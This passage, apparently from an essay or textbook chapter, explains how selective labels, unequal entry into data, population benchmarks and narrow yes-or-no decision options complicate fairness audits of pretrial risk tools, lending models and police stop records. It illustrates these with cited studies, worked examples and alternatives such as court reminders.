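A judge could reply that the police, not the court, decide whom to arrest. A bank could say that it cannot approve people who do not apply. Both would have a good argument against adjusting the model to fix unequal entry. To reduce the wrongful detentions in group 2 from 120 to 40, the court would have to cut the false positive rate for that group from 20% to about 7%. With the same model, this would require a higher threshold for group 2. Two defendants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their group, and the court would release more people who would reoffend. The bank could not close its gap this way, because even if it approved every creditworthy applicant in group 2, it would make 300 loans, 100 fewer than in group 1.

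This reply may clear the judge of blame, but it does not make the whole policy fair. A city deciding whether to keep using a pretrial tool is responsible for its police as well as its jail, so it should count all 120 wrongful detentions. A model can have equal error rates across groups even when the system as a whole treats those groups unfairly.

The stages also affect one another. If a bank has refused many people in a neighbourhood, their friends may reasonably decide not to apply. In court, each arrest or conviction can become part of the record that officials use the next time. *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform* found that up to 79% of the racial gap in officers' detention recommendations came from pretrial policy rather than officers' personal bias. Most of that share came from criminal history. A group whose members are arrested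 more often may therefore look riskier each time they return to court, particularly if their records partly reflect heavier policing.

Later decision-makers can sometimes correct an earlier disparity. In the federal court, pretrial services officers recommended release 5 percentage points less often for Black defendants than for white defendants of similar risk, but judges released the two groups at similar rates after the investigation. Grossman and colleagues suggest that judges could do this because they had detailed information by then. At the first hearing, judges usually knew little about the defendant and may have been more willing to accept the prosecutor's request.

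### Changing who gets scored

Institutions often have more control over who gets scored than the objection suggests. If legislators decriminalised marijuana, for example, the police would have fewer grounds for arrest, and the pretrial population could shrink without any change to the model. Suppose such a reform cut the arrest rate among people who would not reoffend from 2% to 1.5% in group 1 and from 6% to 3% in group 2. Wrongful detentions would fall to 30 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. If the court instead used a better model with a false positive rate of 15%, they would fall to 30 and 90, and group 2 would still have three times as many as group 1.

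Legislators can decriminalise conduct, which a court cannot do, and prosecutors can use the discretion they already have. In the federal court, prosecutors did not ask for detention in 15% of the cases where they were entitled to a hearing. Grossman and colleagues suggest that lawmakers reconsider this entitlement to a hearing, and that judges and prosecutors get risk information before the first hearing, as they already do in many other federal districts. They also estimate that releasing everyone with a criminal history score of 4 or below would have freed about 750 more people over the decade, with about 100 more missed hearings, arrests or revoked releases. That increase could have been about 350 if the people in jail were much riskier than their records indicated. Safety and Justice Challenge's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities From Arrest to Sentencing* (2026) recommends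 that public defenders take an active part in release hearings and that people of all races have equal access to ways out of the system.

A bank usually wants more people to apply. If outreach raised the share of creditworthy people in group 2 who apply from 30% to 50%, the group would receive 400 loans, the same number as group 1. But advertising to everyone could mostly produce more refusals, given how often lenders already turn down Black applicants. The bank would do better to reach people who wrongly expect a refusal, for instance by telling people their chances before they apply.

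Allegheny County could drop the model's permanent markers for past contact with jail, juvenile probation and public benefits and still predict almost as well. When the ACLU retrained the model without them, its chance of ranking a child whom a court later removed above one who stayed at home fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. The racial gap in recommended investigations also shrank for large households, but only from 17.4 to 15.6 points. Reducing the number of reports might do more to even out which families get scored, but it could also mean that nobody calls about a child in danger. The county's screeners can offer services instead of opening an investigation, which would let some families get help with less of the burden that follows a report.

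## How can fairness be measured beyond the people already scored?

Suppose a city wants to know how its police and courts treat everyone they might affect, including people who never reach a judge. It has no court files on those people, and it doesn't know how the people in its jail would have behaved if released. These are separate gaps in the data, and a method that fills one may not fill the other.

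### Three groups that are easy to confuse

| | Pretrial release | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| People with recorded outcomes | Defendants whom a judge released | Applicants who got a loan |
| People the model scores | Everyone who comes before a judge | Everyone who applies |
| Wider population | Everyone the police could have arrested | Everyone who needs credit |

When labels are selective, outcomes are recorded for only some of the people a model scores. The entry mechanism determines which members of the wider population are scored in the first place. In the 595,186 New York bail cases that Arnold and colleagues studied, judges released 73% of defendants, which leaves about 161,000 cases with no outcome. The data contain nothing about people whom the police saw but did not arrest.

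A police officer's decision can create a gap in the recorded outcomes or in who is scored, depending on what the model is for. If a model advises officers on which pedestrians to search, the outcome is missing for everyone the police did not search. If a model scores defendants in court, the officer's decision helps determine who becomes a defendant and is therefore scored.

An auditor needs outcomes to check error rates and calibration. Equal decision rates can be checked without them, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves that criterion aside. To fill in missing outcomes in their bail simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails if judges acted on information outside the file that also predicts behaviour. Mitchell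 and colleagues add that judges may never have released anyone with certain records. A developer must then extrapolate from other kinds of defendant, or trust the judges and assume that all of these people would have reoffended.

### A fairness adjustment that backfires

A test on the recorded cases can mislead even if outcomes are missing at random and every score is right. Suppose two groups each include 1,000 creditworthy applicants with the same spread of scores. In the past, loan officers lent to all 1,000 in group 1 but turned away most of the lower-scoring people in group 2.

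| Score | Creditworthy applicants in each group | Past borrowers, group 1 | Past borrowers, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 70% | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

If the bank now lends to everyone who scores at least 80%, it approves half the creditworthy applicants in each group. But an auditor who has only the records of past borrowers will calculate approval rates of 50% for group 1 and 83% (500 / 600) for group 2. To equalise them, the bank could raise group 2's threshold to 90%, which lowers its rate to 50% (300 / 600). The model would then pass the test, but the change would harm group 2, which loan officers had already treated more harshly, because the bank would approve only 30% of that group's creditworthy applicants.

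Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, called this problem residual unfairness and proved when it arises. They looked for it in records of Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York programme in which police stopped pedestrians and searched some of them. They trained a model to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon was innocent, and imagined the police using it to choose whom to stop. They set a threshold for each of five racial groups so that, in the stop records, the model wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every group.

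To estimate how the model would work across the city, Kallus and Zhou used census figures on race for each police precinct to give more weight to stops of the kinds of people under-represented in the records. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white people, 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment, which also equalised the share of armed people the model missed, narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

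The weights correct only for race and precinct. Within each precinct and racial group, Kallus and Zhou assumed that the target population resembled the people police had stopped, even in officers' reasons for suspicion. Most pedestrians give an officer no such reason, so the estimates probably describe a more balanced set of stops better than they describe New Yorkers in general.

### How police records can hide bias

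Researchers often use police records to study whether officers treat people differently by race after stopping them. The answer can be wrong if race also affected whom officers stopped. Suppose police encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in the same mix of situations. In each group, 100 encounters are serious, and officers stop the person whatever their race. Another 100 are minor, and officers stop only the minority civilians. They use force in 30% of serious stops of white civilians, 40% of serious stops of minority civilians, and 10% of minor stops. The records do not show which stops were serious.

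| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians the police see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops | 100 | 200 |
| Stops with force | 30 | 50 |
| Force per stop | 30% | 25% |
| Force per civilian seen | 3% | 5% |

An analyst who has only the stops will conclude that police are rougher with white civilians. Controlling for time and place would not help, because the situations were already alike before officers chose whom to stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, derived the size of the error. If ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made had the person been white, then

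effect of race on force, per minority stop = (minority rate − white rate) + ρ × white rate

Here ρ is 0.5, so the effect is 25% − 30% + 0.5 × 30%, or 10 percentage points. Of the 50 minority civilians who experienced force, 20 would have avoided it if they had been white.

The formula assumes that officers report all uses of force and never stop a white person in a situation where they would let a minority person pass. It also assumes that force is at least as likely in situations where officers would stop a person of any race as in those where they would stop only a minority person. Finally, it assumes that police meet white and minority civilians in similar situations, once the analyst accounts for the recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues consider this last assumption strong, but point out that earlier studies needed it too.

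For about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, an analysis that assumes no bias in the stops implies that officers handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race. Correcting for bias in the stops raises that estimate to about 56,000, and raises the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

The stop records are compatible with almost any value of ρ, so Knox and colleagues had to take a value, roughly a third, from earlier research. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, reported that a coding error had set ρ at 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians. Fixing it changes the numbers slightly and none of the conclusions. If officers rarely stop people because of race, the correction based on ρ would be much smaller.

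### When biased searches lower a group's predicted risk

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, showed that a model trained on biased records can reverse the bias instead of repeating it.

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians have files that look the same. In each group, 200 people behave suspiciously and 40% of them carry contraband, while 5% of the other 800 do, so 12% of each group carries contraband. Officers notice the suspicious behaviour but do not record it. They search every Black pedestrian, but only the white pedestrians who behave suspiciously. A model trained on this data will learn different things depending on the outcome the developer chooses to predict.

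| What the model predicts | Training cases | Prediction for white pedestrians | Prediction for Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband | People the police searched | 40% | 12% |
| Being searched | Everyone | 20% | 100% |
| Being searched and found with contraband | Everyone | 8% | 12% |

A model trained only on the searches would direct officers toward white pedestrians, because the police searched only the most suspicious of them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It requires that the developer train the model on the outcome itself, using only people whose outcome is known, and that officers demand less evidence before searching Black people. Officers must also use information that predicts contraband but is missing from the model's data. The recorded outcomes must be accurate, which they would not be if officers planted evidence. The model must also be able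 to use race or infer it from other data.

The model reproduces the bias if the developer instead predicts the officers' decisions, or assumes that everyone they did not search was carrying nothing. In practice, hiring tools often learn from managers' past choices, and some medical models count untested patients as healthy.

Reversal can also happen when bias produces fewer records. If a loan officer lends only to the Black applicants who are most impressive in ways their files don't show, the Black borrowers in the records will repay unusually often. A model trained on these records will then overestimate how likely other Black applicants with similar files are to repay.

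Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York searches from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some searches to simulate police with different degrees of bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the model. As the simulated police became more biased against Black people, the model trained to predict contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the two alternative targets placed more there.

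This is compatible with Kallus and Zhou's result, though both studies used stop-and-frisk data. Kallus and Zhou mostly assumed that past decisions depended on recorded facts, so the scores were right and the harm came from adjusting thresholds to fit a skewed set of cases. Rambachan and Roth assumed that officers relied on unrecorded facts, which makes the scores wrong, and they made no adjustments afterwards. An auditor therefore can't tell which group a model will favour just from knowing that the police were biased.

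Rambachan and Roth's conditions may fail for a pretrial tool that predicts rearrest, because police bias can affect who is rearrested. There is also some evidence that selective labels are not the main cause of unfairness in New York's courts. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct (missing court or being arrested again). Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. The gap came from inputs such as prior felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants who posed the same risk.

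### What the remedies assume

| Method | Main assumption | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Near-random assignment of judges | Judges hear similar cases, and lenient judges' results show what would happen if a court released everyone | Everyone who comes before a judge |
| Random audits | The institution can obtain the outcome for anyone it picks | Everyone in the pool it picks from |
| Bounds | The missing outcomes differ from the recorded ones by no more than a stated amount | Usually the people the model scores |
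| Population benchmarks | Researchers know who belongs to the wider population and how they differ from the people in the records | The wider population |

Arnold and colleagues' study of bail decisions shows how judge assignment can fill in missing outcomes. Suppose that judges who release 70% of Black defendants find that 26% of those released commit misconduct. The figure is 28% for judges who release 80% and 30% for judges who release 90%. If the judges hear similar cases, extending this trend suggests that 32% would commit misconduct if a judge released every Black defendant.

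A judge who hears 1,000 of these cases might release 700 people, of whom 182 commit misconduct and 518 do not. If 320 of the 1,000 would commit misconduct if released, the other 680 would not, and the judge released 518 of those 680, or 76%. Repeating the calculation for white defendants shows whether the judge treats people who pose the same risk alike. In New York, white defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants', and 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same misconduct potential. The two-thirds estimate for disparate impact comes from this comparison.

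Some judges released 85% or more, but none released everyone, so the result depends on the shape of the line used to extrapolate to full release. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. That assumption could fail if a judge also orders addiction treatment.

The method covers only people who have come before a judge. Arnold and colleagues say that they hold policing fixed. If heavy patrols make a Black defendant more likely to be arrested again for the same conduct, the method counts this as a real difference in risk.

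Random audits require no extrapolation. Arnold and colleagues describe an ideal experiment that reveals the outcome for people chosen at random, much as the IRS's random audits did for tax returns. A bank could lend to 600 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and estimate the repayment rate for such applicants to within about 4 percentage points. If each loan was $1,000 and 40% of the borrowers defaulted, the bank could lose up to $240,000. A court would have to release people whom a judge considers dangerous, which is much harder to justify. Even a perfect audit covers only the pool from which the institution draws, so the IRS's random audits could not reveal anything about people who never filed a return.

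Researchers can calculate bounds without any experiment. The judge in the example jailed 300 people. If none of them would have committed misconduct, the judge released 63% of the people who posed no risk (518 / 818). If all 300 would have, the judge released 100% of them. Researchers can rarely tell from a range this wide which group a court treats worse. If the jailed defendants were at least as risky as those released, but no more than twice as risky, the range narrows to between 70% and 78%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting ranges of this kind, with limits that come from knowledge of the field, though someone still has to justify a limit such as "twice as risky".

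Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, tested a related approach on synthetic data modelled on 165,000 bail cases. Although they withheld most of the facts about each defendant from their model, its estimated ranges for the rate of missed hearings included the true rate. They warn that the ranges will be unreliable if the model misrepresents how hidden facts affect decisions.

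Bounds can sometimes answer a practical question even when they leave the error rates uncertain. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close the two groups' decision rates are. In some cases they can show that an existing yes-or-no rule is not the best available, whatever the missing outcomes are. They can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. A regulator could require the change without knowing how any jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

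### Choosing whom to compare people with

None of this applies to people the police never arrested, unless researchers know something about how people enter the data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) gives a condition under which one result carries over to the full population. If people in the data with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group, this will also hold in the full population when group membership makes no difference to who enters the data, both among people with the same score and among people with the same score and outcome. For arrests, people usually disagree about whether group membership makes a difference.

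Knox and colleagues propose also collecting the total numbers of white and minority civilians whom police encounter. Traffic cameras or officers' body cameras could supply these totals. In the stop example, both totals are 1,000, so police used force against 3% of the white civilians they encountered and 5% of the minority civilians. The method still assumes that police encounter the two groups in similar situations. It includes people whom officers saw and did not stop, but it does not assess a decision to send more officers to one neighbourhood.

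Many studies compare police records with a population benchmark instead. Suppose a minority group makes up 60% of the people police stop.

| Benchmark | The group's share of the benchmark | Share of stops ÷ share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 25% | 2.4 |
| People the police see | 40% | 1.5 |
| People who commit the offence | 50% | 1.2 |

All three ratios can be accurate. Residents are the natural benchmark for someone who thinks the burden of policing should fall evenly on a city's communities. Someone who thinks offending makes a person a proper target of police attention will prefer offenders, but using this benchmark means accepting the law's definition of an offence. It can also hide the harm done when police stop many innocent members of one group. Using the people police see as the benchmark means taking the patrol routes as given.

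Each benchmark also has practical problems. Knox and colleagues distrust resident counts because police often stop people who live elsewhere. Offenders are hard to count without using arrests, which depend on the policing being examined. An unsuitable benchmark can reverse a conclusion. Knox and colleagues describe a since-retracted study of fatal police shootings, in which Johnson and colleagues (2019) found that most victims were white and concluded that there was no bias against minorities. That conclusion would follow only if police encountered white and minority civilians equally often.

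For loans and benefits, the usual benchmark is eligible people, which takes the eligibility rules as given. If a lender requires two years at the same address, an auditor using this benchmark will leave out everyone who moves often, while an auditor who thinks the rule is unfair would count them. Arnold and colleagues also chose a benchmark when they compared defendants with the same misconduct potential, and they based it on the judges' legal task. Someone who also counted the harm to children would want to compare sole carers with other sole carers.

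Better data cannot settle which benchmark is fair, but an auditor can report results against several. In the example, the minority group is over-represented on every benchmark, so people who disagree about the right one could still agree that something needs explaining. If the group made up 70% of offenders, the last ratio would fall below 1, and they would have to argue about what obligations the police have, and to whom.

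## What does a fairness test miss when the available decisions are too few?

Mitchell and colleagues point out that a fairness criterion can show whether a court distributes its decisions evenly, but not whether any of those decisions is acceptable. Suppose an auditor knows every defendant's outcome, and everyone agrees whom to compare the defendants with. The auditor can then check whether a court detains two groups equally often and makes the same mistakes about both. A court that jailed every defendant would pass, with a detention rate and a false positive rate of 100% in each group.

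Laws, budgets and local services limit the actions a decision-maker can choose from (the decision space), and researchers often narrow them further when they turn decisions into data.

### How a range of options becomes yes or no

Even Mitchell and colleagues' simplified pretrial example has three options: release, bail and detention. An analyst who reduces these to a yes-or-no decision has to count bail as either release or detention. If a judge sets bail at $2,500, one defendant may pay and go home while another stays in jail for lack of money. An analyst who records both as released will miss the difference. In 2012, 12% of the people in New Jersey's jails were there only because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*).

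Release can also mean very different things. In New Jersey, it ranges from no conditions to weekly contact with an officer plus GPS tracking or confinement at home. Suppose a court releases 80% of each of two groups, but puts GPS devices on 10% of one group and 40% of the other. An auditor who only has data on who was released or detained will find no difference between the groups.

A fairness test also misses differences in loan terms when the only recorded decisions are to grant or deny. A bank could approve 80% of applicants in both groups while charging one group 6% interest and the other 9%. On a $10,000 loan, the difference is $300 a year.

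A bank may also refuse people it could have lent to on other terms. The bank in the earlier example, which earned $10 on a repaid loan and lost $60 on a default, would refuse someone with an 85% chance of repaying, because its threshold was about 89%. If it could charge that person enough to earn $16, the threshold would fall to about 82%, and the loan would be worth making unless the higher price made default much more likely. Whether expensive credit is better for this person than no credit is a value judgement, but nobody has to make it if the bank can only approve or refuse the loan.

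### Twenty people in jail or five more missed hearings

Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would miss a hearing if the court released them without help. The court jails the 20 people with the highest risk scores. Ten of them would have missed a hearing and ten would have attended, so the court prevents ten missed hearings and jails ten people needlessly. Ten of the people it releases miss a hearing.

The court could instead release everyone and send reminders. If reminders cut missed hearings by a quarter, 15 people would miss court and nobody would go to jail.

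An auditor could test the detention policy by dividing the defendants into two groups of 50. Suppose that in each group ten people would miss court, and the court jails ten, five of whom would have attended. Each group then has a detention rate of 20%, a false positive rate of 12.5% (5 / 40) and a positive predictive value of 50%, so the policy passes on all three measures. But these figures only compare the groups under one policy, so the auditor never has to ask how many people would have come to court with a reminder.

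Whoever chooses between the policies has to judge whether preventing five more missed hearings justifies jailing 20 people, half of whom would have attended anyway. The weights used earlier, 10 units of harm for a missed hearing and 4 for each detention, make that judgement explicit. Suppose also that reminders reduce everyone's risk by a quarter.

| Policy | Missed hearings | People jailed | Total harm |
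|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone without help | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Jail the 20 with the highest scores | 10 | 20 | 180 |
| Release everyone with reminders | 15 | 0 | 150 |
| Jail the same 20 and remind the others | 7.5 | 20 | 155 |

If the court can only release or detain, jailing the 20 is the better policy. If it can also send reminders, releasing everyone with reminders is better, even though a detention does as much harm as before. More generally, without reminders, jailing the 20 does less harm than releasing everyone if each detention does less than 5 units of harm. With reminders, jailing the 20 and reminding the others does less harm than releasing and reminding everyone only if each detention does less than 3.75 units. People who estimate the harm of a detention at between 3.75 and 5 units would therefore support detention only if reminders were unavailable.

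Some people would reject this arithmetic. A defence lawyer might think it wrong to jail ten people who would have come to court, however many missed hearings that prevents. A prosecutor might say that a missed hearing in a serious case does far more than 10 units of harm, because a victim has to wait longer for a trial. They could have this argument about any policy that jails people, but they have little reason to when the only choice is between two versions of a risk model.

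### Do reminders and free transport work?

The assumption that reminders prevent a quarter of missed hearings is close to the best result in a New York City trial. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) studied people with a summons for a low-level offence, such as drinking from an open container in public. The old summons form listed the court date near the bottom, below details such as the person's height and hair colour. A new form had the date at the top and a warning on the front that missing court would lead to a warrant.

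Police officers switched to the new form at different times as they used up their old pads. The researchers compared people who received an officer's last old forms with people who received the same officer's first new ones. About 47% of people with the old form missed court, and the new form reduced this by 6.2 percentage points.

They then randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given a phone number to receive either no texts or three in the week before the hearing. The most effective texts combined a warning about the warrant with advice on planning the trip. They reduced missed hearings from 37.9% to 28.0%, a relative reduction of 26%.

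Courts do not usually jail people before trial for such minor offences, so this was an easier setting than the one in the example. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, ran a trial with clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, some of whom faced felony charges. They also measured how many clients later went to jail for missing a hearing.

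There is less evidence for providing transport. In *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (2022), Brough, Freedman and colleagues randomly chose days on which defendants leaving jail in Seattle would receive a free public transport card.

| Trial | People | Outcome | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbane and colleagues, any text | 23,243 | Missed hearing | 37.9% | 29.9% |
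| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, texts | 5,709 | Warrant for missing the first hearing | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, texts | 5,709 | Jailed for a missed hearing | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Brough and colleagues, transport cards | 468 | Missed first pretrial hearing | 42% | 47% |

The case for texts is fairly strong, though the results vary. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier trials of automated texts. Two, including the one in New York, showed clear reductions in missed hearings, and two showed smaller reductions that could have been due to chance. In the fifth, people who received texts had slightly more warrants, but this could also have been due to chance. The Santa Clara texts cost about 60 cents per case. Over the whole trial, the share of clients with at least one warrant fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, so the county's public defender spent roughly $20 for each client who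 avoided a warrant.

The Seattle trial is much less conclusive. The researchers had planned for 4,000 people, but the pandemic stopped them at 468. Many of the early cards carried only $15, and half of these ran out within 22 days, although the average hearing was about four weeks away. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers could not rule out a reduction of 6 percentage points in missed hearings, or of 15 points for later cards that gave two to three months of free travel. Even with a 6-point reduction, Brough and colleagues estimate that preventing one missed hearing would cost at least $900. A taxi to the courthouse might work better than a bus pass, but a court would need to test it.

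Courts may have been slow to try reminders, despite their low cost, partly because people assume defendants miss hearings on purpose. In one of Fishbane and colleagues' online experiments, 43% of participants preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to heavier penalties for reducing missed hearings, compared with 65% for other lapses, such as missed medical appointments and unpaid bills. Among 145 criminal justice professionals in a similar experiment, 89% preferred reminders or clearer paperwork. Someone who thinks people skip court deliberately will look for better ways to identify and punish them, and may never consider a text message as an alternative to jail.

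Reminders also change what a risk score means. A person who had a 50% risk of missing court before the county sent reminders might have a 37.5% risk afterwards. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that many pretrial tools were trained on data from hearings held without reminders, so they may overestimate the risk of people who now receive them. In the example, if a court kept jailing the same 20 people, an average of 12.5 of them would have attended with a reminder, compared with ten without one.

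Neither text trial tested what would happen if a court released people it would otherwise have jailed. Reminders might do nothing for the 20 defendants with the highest scores but still prevent a quarter of the missed hearings among the other 80. Releasing everyone with reminders would then lead to 17.5 missed hearings and 175 units of harm. Jailing the 20 and reminding the others would be the best policy, with 155 units of harm if each detention counts as 4. The court therefore needs to know whom reminders help, as well as who is likely to miss court.

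### The people at highest risk may not benefit most

Liu and colleagues distinguish a person's risk without help from the treatment effect, the difference that help makes. Let Y(0) be 1 if a person would miss court without help, and Y(1) be 1 if they would miss it with help. If V is what the court knows about the person, then

risk = P(Y(0) = 1 | V)

treatment effect = P(Y(0) = 1 | V) − P(Y(1) = 1 | V)

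A person in jail can't miss a hearing, so for detention the second probability in the lower line is zero and the effect equals the risk. A court with a fixed number of jail places can therefore prevent the most missed hearings by ranking people by risk, as in the New York bail simulation. Liu and colleagues compare this kind of problem to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The person already knows what an umbrella does and only needs a forecast of rain.

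Most kinds of help are less certain to work. Suppose a court can pay for 100 rides and has 200 defendants who might use them.

| | Higher-risk defendants | Lower-risk defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Risk of missing court without a ride | 60% | 30% |
| Risk of missing court with a ride | 55% | 10% |
| Missed hearings prevented by 100 rides | 5 | 20 |

The higher-risk people might be deliberately avoiding court or struggling with addiction, while the lower-risk people mostly lack a car. A perfectly calibrated risk score would then lead the court to give every ride to the higher-risk group and prevent only a quarter of the missed hearings it could have prevented.

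Liu and colleagues describe a real mismatch of this kind. A US programme scored unemployed workers from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. The economist Dan Black and his co-authors reported in 2003 that workers' predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

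In Cook County, Illinois, the court used a chart that recommended supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for defendants whose Public Safety Assessment scores were above a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimated how much supervision reduced missed hearings. The effect was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, which partly supports the chart's recommendations. But at the same level of risk, the average effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. If the court had chosen people by the size of the effect, it might have monitored more white defendants.

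These estimates come from court records, not a randomized trial, and they could be wrong if judges supervised people for reasons missing from those records. Liu and colleagues do not think the estimates settle what the county should do. The estimates do show why supervising the riskiest people needs a reason beyond efficiency. One possible reason is that riskier people deserve closer scrutiny, but someone would have to defend that view.

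There can still be good reasons to choose people by risk. Many people think housing or medical care should go to those in the worst position, even if others would gain more from it. Risk is also easier to estimate than the effect of help. A court can observe what a person did with a ride or without one, but never both, so it has to infer the ride's effect by comparing different people, ideally in a randomised trial.

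When help is scarce, fairness criteria become useful again. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a fictional city where 5,000 white and 5,000 Black people have upcoming court dates and there isn't enough money to offer them all a ride. In this example, a programme designed only to maximise attendance would spend more on white clients, while offering rides to an equal share of each group would lead to fewer appearances overall. Distance can create this kind of conflict. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) assumes that a ride costs $5 a mile in a similar problem. At that price, $400 would pay for 40 two-mile trips but only ten eight-mile trips, so a programme aimed at getting the most appearances for the money would tend to favour people who live near the court.

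### When more help is worth more than a better forecast

Schools and universities also use risk scores, and their experience suggests that a warning achieves little unless somebody can act on it. Wisconsin introduced a statewide system in 2012 to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. According to Liu and colleagues, an observational study found that it had weak or no effects on students' success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of a programme that combined data with advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study covered schoolchildren and the other university students, in different states and with different methods. But the trial tested the forecast and the help together, and a university needs to know their combined effect before paying for them.

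Advising staff on which kind of help works best is not always enough either. In an earlier pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. Liu and colleagues report that the caseworkers largely ignored it.

If an agency has money to improve a programme, it can spend it on a more accurate model or on serving more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out when each is the better choice. They measured a programme by the share of the worst-off people it reaches, and defined

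prediction-access ratio = extra share reached by expanding capacity / extra share reached by improving prediction

Capacity is the share of the population the programme can screen. R² measures the quality of prediction as the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. Suppose an agency could reach 30 more people in need by raising capacity by 10 percentage points, or 15 more by raising R² by 10 points. The ratio of the two gains is 2, so the agency should expand capacity unless that increase costs more than twice as much as the increase in R².

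In the paper's mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the programme can screen no more people than are in need. These conditions describe many public programmes. Better prediction is most valuable when a predictive model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, because any improvement helps, or when the model is nearly perfect and the programme has just enough places for everyone in need.

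The researchers then trained a model on records of German jobseekers to predict how long each person would be out of work. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, which is how German law defines long-term unemployment. The model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. For 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 150 will become long-term unemployed, the results imply the following.

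| Jobseekers the office can screen | Long-term unemployed people it reaches | Share of the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 28% |
| 250 | 84 | 56% |
| About 400 | About 113 | 75% |

The office would double the number of people in need it reaches, from 42 to 84, by screening 150 more people. The choice of model mattered less. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues replaced their model with a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper, the share of people in need it reached fell by only 1–8%. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and caseworkers would find the tree easier to understand.

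The result depends on what happens to people after the office selects them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that selecting someone who doesn't need help does no harm, which is reasonable for an extra interview at a job centre but not for a night in jail. They also count the people a programme finds rather than the people it helps. If the job centre's training is useless, screening more people will put more of them through it without helping them.

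Waiting for better data can also make help come too late. Suppose 100 tenants are behind on rent. Twenty have a 50% chance of eviction each month, and the other 80 have a 5% chance. A city that waits two months for more payment records will know more about each tenant, but on average only five of the 20 most vulnerable people will still be in their homes. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, proved in a mathematical model that waiting can even make the ranking worse. The most vulnerable people are the easiest to identify, and once they have been evicted, those left to rank are more alike. The effect is strongest when risks are very unequal. They did not test the model on a real programme, but it shows that an agency that concentrates on accuracy can also lose the option of acting early.

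### What happened when states changed the options

New Jersey changed its judges' options on 1 January 2017. Before then, courts could hold someone without bail only for certain serious charges. To hold anyone else, judges set bail higher than the person could pay. The reform nearly eliminated money bail and created a monitoring programme, but it let prosecutors ask for detention without bail in many more cases. Courts began using the PSA at the same time.

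Anderson and colleagues estimated the effects by projecting the trends from before the reform and comparing them with what happened afterwards. They found only three cases in 2017 in which a judge set bail as an initial condition of release. Judges released a larger share of defendants without conditions, and people spent less time in jail in the month after their arrest. Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* reports that the number who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third.

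The risk tool wasn't solely responsible for the improvement. New Jersey also set deadlines for bringing cases to trial, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ Bail Reform Showing Early Signs of Success, Report Finds* reports that arrests fell by 12.5%, mostly for the least serious charges. The study measured the combined effect of all these changes, so it can't show whether judges would have released as many people if they'd had the same scores but the old options, or the new options but no scores.

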